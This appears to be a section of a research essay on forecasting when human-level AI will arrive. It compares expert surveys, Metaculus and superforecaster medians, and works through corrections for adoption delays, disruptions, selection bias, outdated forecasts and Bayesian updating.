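Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that human and organizational change will limit the speed of AI's effects more than progress in AI will. They think AI capabilities will keep improving quickly. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They don't treat these limits as permanent, and ask whether computer simulation and different rules could make testing faster.

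They contrast this with a view they attribute to many heads of AI companies, that superintelligence will simply remove such obstacles. A more modest reply is that AI able to do research can also help people adopt it, by designing better trials, writing software for each hospital or developing robots for physical work. Human institutions would still have to approve the results but would have much less of the work to do themselves.

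Some evidence supports the reply. METR's estimate, which Lifland and colleagues rely on, implies that AI has already made Anthropic's progress much faster. But Anthropic was using its own product for its own research and didn't have to convince an outside regulator or customer first. This is evidence that AI spreads quickly within AI research, but it tells us little about how quickly AI would spread in hospitals or on building sites.

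The effect of any such delay on the figure for 2050 is simple to calculate. If the effects of AI arrive L years after the ability, the probability that they come after 2050 is

1 − F(2050 − L)

where F is the forecast for the ability. The table applies this to two 2026 forecasts, the expert panel's for AGI and the Metaculus community's for general AI.

| Delay between ability and effect | Expert panel, beyond 2050 (derived) | Metaculus, beyond 2050 (derived) |
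| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60% | 10% |
| 10 years | 78% | 18% |
| 20 years | at least 80% | about 50% |

A ten-year delay adds 18 points to the panel's figure and only 8 to the Metaculus figure, because the panel gives AGI a much higher chance of arriving in the 2040s than Metaculus users do. A Metaculus user would have to expect a delay of about 20 years, similar to those the economists describe for earlier technologies, to think the effects as likely to come after 2050 as before it.

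The same formula works for physical labor. The panel's definition of AGI covers only occupations that are mainly non-physical, so the 60 percent doesn't cover when robots will be able to do the rest. If robots take another ten years, the panel's probability that machines won't be able to do both kinds of work until after 2050 is also about 78 percent.

The panel's definition also requires the system to be commercially available, which has little to do with ability. If a government banned the sale of such systems, or a developer kept one for its own use, AGI by this definition could arrive years after someone had built the system.

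### War, collapse and deliberate delay

A simple sum shows how much the HLMI question's condition matters. Suppose there is a probability d of a disruption that halts science for decades. If C is the probability beyond 2050 without the disruption and D is the probability with it, the overall figure is

(1 − d) × C + d × D

If there is a 10 percent chance of a disruption long enough to rule out HLMI before 2051 (d = 0.10 and D = 1), the survey's 44 to 49 percent rises to 50 to 54 percent. The condition matters more when the original figure is lower. For a forecaster who starts at 10 percent, the same disruption raises the figure to 19 percent.

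This correction applies only to forecasts that assume no disruption. The FAOL and Metaculus questions contain no such assumption, so their answers should already allow for war and collapse, and adding 10 percent would count those risks twice.

The calculation also assumes that the disruption comes before HLMI does. A 10 percent chance spread evenly over the years to 2050 is about 0.4 percent a year. The chance that the disruption comes first is therefore about 2 percent if HLMI would otherwise arrive in 2030, and about 8 percent if it would otherwise arrive in 2045. People who expect HLMI early are right to worry less about this condition, even though the simple formula seems to affect them most.

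A deliberate slowdown could begin at once. Lifland and colleagues left this possibility out when they forecast a superhuman AI researcher for 2027, although their own group, the AI Futures Project, wants a slowdown. According to Axios' *First look*, the group has proposed an agreement among the major powers, with a verified slowdown by the United States and China, that would delay superintelligence until 2040.

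If that plan worked as intended, it would make the forecast for 2027 wrong without delaying superintelligence past 2050. Its effect on the probability of arrival after 2050 depends on whether governments would lift the restrictions on schedule. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of arrival after 2050 is 15 percent without a slowdown and 40 percent with one, and that a slowdown is 30 percent likely. The overall probability is 0.70 × 15 + 0.30 × 40, or 22.5 percent. A forecast that ignores the possibility of a slowdown would be 7.5 percentage points too low.

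## How much of the disagreement comes from who was asked, and when?

In October 2022, on two nearly identical questions, tournament superforecasters gave arrival after 2050 a probability 20 to 30 percentage points higher than Metaculus users did. Over the next four years, Metaculus users lowered their probability by about the same amount. Who is asked and when therefore matter roughly as much as how arrival is defined.

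### Three groups in one month

The 2022 tournament's date question and Metaculus' general AI question share three of their four tests. Hadshar gives the medians for both as of the end of October 2022.

| Group | Median | Probability beyond 2050 (derived) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metaculus users | 2040 | about 36% |
| Tournament experts | 2046 | 39–46% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2060 | 58–68% |

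The Metaculus percentage assumes that the community's curve had about the same shape then as in 2026.

The fourth test can't explain why the Metaculus date was 20 years earlier than the superforecasters' date. Metaculus used a model-car test, which should have led to a later date than the tournament's video-game test.

Forecasting skill doesn't explain it either. Samotsvety, whose members also have excellent records, had an average median of 2041 less than three months later. Its most skeptical member's median was 2060, the same as the typical superforecaster's in the tournament. Samotsvety used a different test, and ChatGPT came out in between, but 19 years is a large gap between groups with similar skills. The more obvious difference is that Samotsvety's members had chosen to spend time on AI, as had many Metaculus users. Studying AI may lead people to expect it sooner, or people who expect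 it soon may be more inclined to study it, and these data fit both explanations.

### People who work on AI risk

Early dates are most common among people who have made AI risk their career. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, asked attendees in what year AGI would be 50 percent likely. They defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers adopted it. Fifty-nine people agreed to share their answers. The median answer was 2033, half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and all fell between 2027 and 2045.

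Each of the 59 therefore put less than half of their probability after 2050, and most of them probably far less. Among the 48 who also named a year for a 25 percent chance, the median answer was 2030. If a typical respondent's cumulative probability rises as steeply after their median year as before it, about 7 percent of the probability lies beyond 2050. If the curve flattens as the Metaculus curve does, the figure is about 18 percent. The expert panel's figure two months later was 60 percent, for a definition of AGI that leaves out physical work. The attendees' definition covers many manual jobs, which some said had pushed their dates later, so the difference in wording again makes the gap between the groups look smaller than it is.

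Selection could produce much of this gap even if everyone reasoned well. Suppose 1,000 people consider working on AI safety, half of whom expect AGI by 2040 and half after 2060. If 20 percent of the first half and 4 percent of the second half enter the field, it will have 100 people who expect AGI early and 20 who expect it late. A survey of the field would find that five in six expect AGI by 2040, although the original group was evenly split. People who worry mainly about AI's present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and wouldn't usually attend such a meeting, which narrows the range of opinion further.

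Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to see a higher risk of human extinction or permanent loss of control, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). It is probably stronger among people in general, because the meeting left out most people who see little risk, and removing one end of a range usually weakens a correlation.

The narrow range of answers is also little help in estimating the probability of arrival after 2050. It shows how far apart the 59 medians were, but that probability depends on how uncertain each person was. Daniel Kokotajlo's median in January 2026 would have been well within the attendees' range, yet he reportedly gave a 10 percent chance that superintelligence would arrive after 2195 or never.

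Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a forecasting survey that used the researchers' definition of HLMI. Half of the survey's 421 participants expected HLMI by 2030 and 90 percent expected it by 2040, according to Epoch AI. AI researchers had given a median of 2047 little more than a year earlier. Most participants had found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or X posts. Nearly three quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, so a divide between insiders and outsiders doesn't fully explain the 17-year gap. The definitions may not match exactly, because AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the question as covering only cognitive tasks, while Epoch AI's wording covers every task.

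### Did a biased sample of researchers respond?

AI Impacts chose whom to invite, so its respondents didn't select themselves as newsletter readers do, but 85 percent of invitees didn't answer. Besides the differences by citations and region, Grace and colleagues found that industry researchers were only 61 percent as likely to respond as the average invitee, and women 66 percent as likely. Neither difference should affect the forecast dates much, because most of the demographic factors they checked had little connection with forecasts of HLMI.

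In 2023, 95 percent of respondents finished the survey, compared with 73 percent in 2022, and on average 96 percent of those who saw a question answered it. Grace adds that about 15 percent of people who opened the survey left without answering anything, after seeing at most three pages.

Researchers who refused to take part because of their opinions could still bias the result. Grace knows of a few, and a tiny informal poll suggested that such researchers could make up 10 percent of non-respondents, which she considers unlikely. Even if they did, and all of them gave a 95 percent chance of arrival after 2050, the survey's figure would rise only from 44–49 percent to 48–53 percent, assuming the other non-respondents agreed with the respondents.

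These checks compare researchers who answered with those who didn't, so they can't show whether AI researchers as a profession expect too much of AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that expert surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about their field's potential. That bias would make the researchers' forecast dates too early, but their dates for mathematics, at least, have turned out to be far too late.

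### How the Metaculus median moved

| Date of reading | Median for general AI | Probability beyond 2050 (derived) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2020 | about 2070 | 65% |
| October 2022 | 2040 | 36% |
| August 2025 | July 2032 | 16% |
| July to October 2026 | November 2030 | 10% |

The first two percentages again depend on assuming that the curve had the same shape as in 2026. Much of the fall came in 2022. One tournament team wrote that year that the median had dropped by 15 years in recent months, to 2042. Users' estimate of the chance that a machine would match graduate students in an exam before 2040 also rose, from 60 percent to 96 percent by November 2025.

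The median has sometimes moved later. Grace and colleagues report a median of 2039 in 2023 and 2031 at some point in 2025, but by that autumn it was June 2033. Extending the trend of early 2022 in a straight line would have put AGI in October 2023. Some of researchers' forecasts have also moved later. Of the 18 specific tasks AI Impacts asked about in 2016, 15 had later forecast dates in 2023.

It is tempting to conclude that the forecasters of 2020 were careless and that today's forecasters will also have to move their dates earlier. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks. A well-calibrated forecaster can't expect to revise a probability in a particular direction, because any revision they could foresee should already be in the forecast. But a long run of surprises in one direction is still possible. In 2020 the community gave arrival by 2050 about a 35 percent chance, and now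 it gives 90 percent. If a well-calibrated forecaster starts at 35 percent, the chance of ever reaching 90 percent is at most

0.35 / 0.90 = 39 percent

since reaching 90 percent more often than that would mean that the event happens in more than 35 percent of cases. A fall like the one in the table is therefore not especially unlikely, even for good forecasters.

The pool of forecasters also changed as the predicted dates moved. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human like AI by 2026* reports that the weakly general AI question grew from about 20 forecasters to 747 by mid-2023, so some of the movement reflects newcomers. The median for that question was then January 2026, which proved too early, and by the second half of 2026 it had moved to September 2027.

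### A mathematics problem 24 years ahead of schedule

In October 2023, AI researchers also forecast when AI would solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without further human input. Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of this by 2050. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that when AI Impacts asked again in December 2024, the median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by its AI agents, that solves the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

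If the yearly chance was constant, a median of 27 years implies that researchers saw about a 7 percent chance of a solution within three years. Singling out the most dramatic case makes the survey look worse than it was. Six of the 39 tasks had medians more than ten years away. If each task's chance was the same every year and the tasks were independent, the probability that AI would do at least one of the six within three years was about 53 percent.

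Stronger evidence comes from several forecasts about mathematics that failed together. AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October 2026, so researchers' forecast that it would take 22 years to prove publishable theorems now also looks far too long. Todd himself had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. In 2025, a quarter of the expert panel gave AI at least an 81 percent chance of solving one by 2040, while another quarter gave it at most 30 percent.

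It isn't clear how much this should change the date for HLMI. In 2023, researchers expected HLMI in 2047, three years before they expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem. They can't have worked out the HLMI date by combining their dates for hard tasks, so moving one of those dates 24 years earlier doesn't move the HLMI date by the same amount.

### Who forecast 2025 and 2026 best?

Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. He estimated that what the leaders expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

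Todd's own forecasts suggest how large the errors were. In August 2025 he joined the expert panel and predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. Most panelists predicted lower scores. The best actual score reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Todd thinks he gave too little weight to the chance that the faster trend since 2024 would continue. But he and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

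The AI Digest's participants, who expected HLMI much sooner than most researchers, did well on many measures. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 41% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 81% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 73% |
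| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These self-selected readers expected a higher FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 than most of the expert panel later expected by the end of 2026, and the readers were right. So people with a strong interest in AI can forecast it more accurately, at least over a year or two.

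The boldest public predictions have a worse record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counted one success among five settled cases as of September 2026. The success was a prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that it would make radiologists obsolete. The site deliberately collects "the loudest" predictions, and five cases are too few to give a meaningful success rate.

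Older survey forecasts also have a mixed record. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* grades milestones from an early researcher survey and counts one, sorting unfamiliar objects into classes, as achieved in 2021, within a year of the median forecast. Researchers had also expected AI to handle phone banking as well as a person by 2022, but the article judged that it still couldn't. Such grades are subjective, as the article notes.

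### Can a good forecast for 2026 support one for 2050?

The AI Futures Project points out that the AI Digest's participants were about right on test scores and had a median of 2030 for HLMI, which would naively mean that HLMI is roughly on track for 2030. But participants who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted the scores just as well as those who expected it sooner, so the results for 2025 give no reason to prefer either group's date.

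This makes sense if the two groups agree about test scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives Ege Erdil and Eli Lifland as an example. Erdil expects HLMI later partly because he thinks test scores are a poor guide to how close it is, so a year of rapidly rising scores can leave both men's views unchanged.

The evidence for Erdil's view comes mainly from work that is hard to grade. Epoch AI notes that the tasks in RE-Bench are unusually "clean", with quick feedback and little going on in parallel, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. In November 2026 it published tests of six recent models on tasks from its own work. Its staff graded the results by hand, and no model met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.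 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan likewise see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

A proof is about as easy to check as work can be, so on this view the Navier–Stokes result is weak evidence of when AI will run a hospital or choose a research program. The reply is that models have also improved quickly at messier work, and that revenue, which depends on what customers find useful, grew almost twice as much as the AI Digest's participants expected. Epoch AI's tests do show that the gap exists in late 2026, but tests of present models can't settle whether it will last another 24 years.

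### Bringing an old forecast up to date

A forecast from 2023 includes some probability for 2024, 2025 and 2026. If the event didn't happen in those years, that probability has to go somewhere else. The corrected probability of arrival after 2050 is

(1 − F(2050)) / (1 − F(2026))

In the 2023 researcher survey, the probability that HLMI arrives by 2050 is about 52 percent. The probability that it arrives by 2026 is about 9 percent, since the curve reaches 10 percent in 2027. HLMI has not arrived, so the probability that it arrives after 2050 rises from 48 percent to 0.48 / 0.91, or about 53 percent.

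The correction is largest for people who expected early arrival. The tournament's superforecasters gave only a 1 percent chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, so their post-2050 figure hardly changes. Samotsvety gave AGI about a 10 percent chance by 2026, which would raise its post-2050 figure from 37 to 41 percent, provided that no system has yet passed its test. Someone who had put 50 percent on arrival by now and 5 percent on arrival after 2050 would have to raise the 5 to 10. In a combined forecast, the formula also gives less weight to people whose early predictions failed, so a respondent who had said 90 percent by 2026 now counts for a tenth as much as one who had said 0.

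This correction uses only the fact that HLMI hasn't arrived. It ignores everything else that has happened since 2023, including the progress that made Metaculus users and many others expect AI sooner. By Bayes' rule, that evidence divides the odds of late arrival by the number of times likelier it was if HLMI arrives by 2050 than if it doesn't:

| Evidence is likelier, if HLMI arrives by 2050, by a factor of | Probability beyond 2050 |
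| --- | --- |
| 1 (no information) | 53% |
| 1.5 | 43% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 10 | 10% |

Readers can't determine the right factor from the survey, because AI Impacts didn't ask researchers how their date for HLMI would change if AI solved a Millennium problem early. Someone who thinks success on checkable tasks reveals little would choose a factor close to 1, while someone who sees mathematics as a sign of general reasoning ability might choose 10. Multiplying separate factors for each surprise would count much of the same evidence twice, because high scores on FrontierMath and solutions to open problems probably have the same causes.

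Another approach is to assume that AI now advances s times as fast as the respondents expected. The 24 years from 2026 to 2050 then bring as much progress as 24 × s years on the old curve:

[1 − F(2026 + 24s)] / [1 − F(2026)]

METR's estimate for Anthropic is one possible value of s. Lifland and colleagues report that METR put the company's progress at about twice its historical rate and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. With s at 2, the formula uses the old curve's value at 2074, which leaves about a 41 percent chance that HLMI arrives after 2050. That chance is about 50 percent with s at 1.3 and about 28 percent with s at 3. This calculation assumes that the higher speed lasts until 2050 and applies to everything HLMI requires, including physical work. It also assumes that the researchers hadn't expected any acceleration, although most of them had already seen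 progress speed up.

Forecasts made in 2026 don't need adjusting for earlier years, because the forecasters already knew that AGI hadn't arrived and had seen most of the recent progress. The month still matters, because the expert panel answered in April and May, before the Navier–Stokes result, and the latest Metaculus reading predates METR's estimate.
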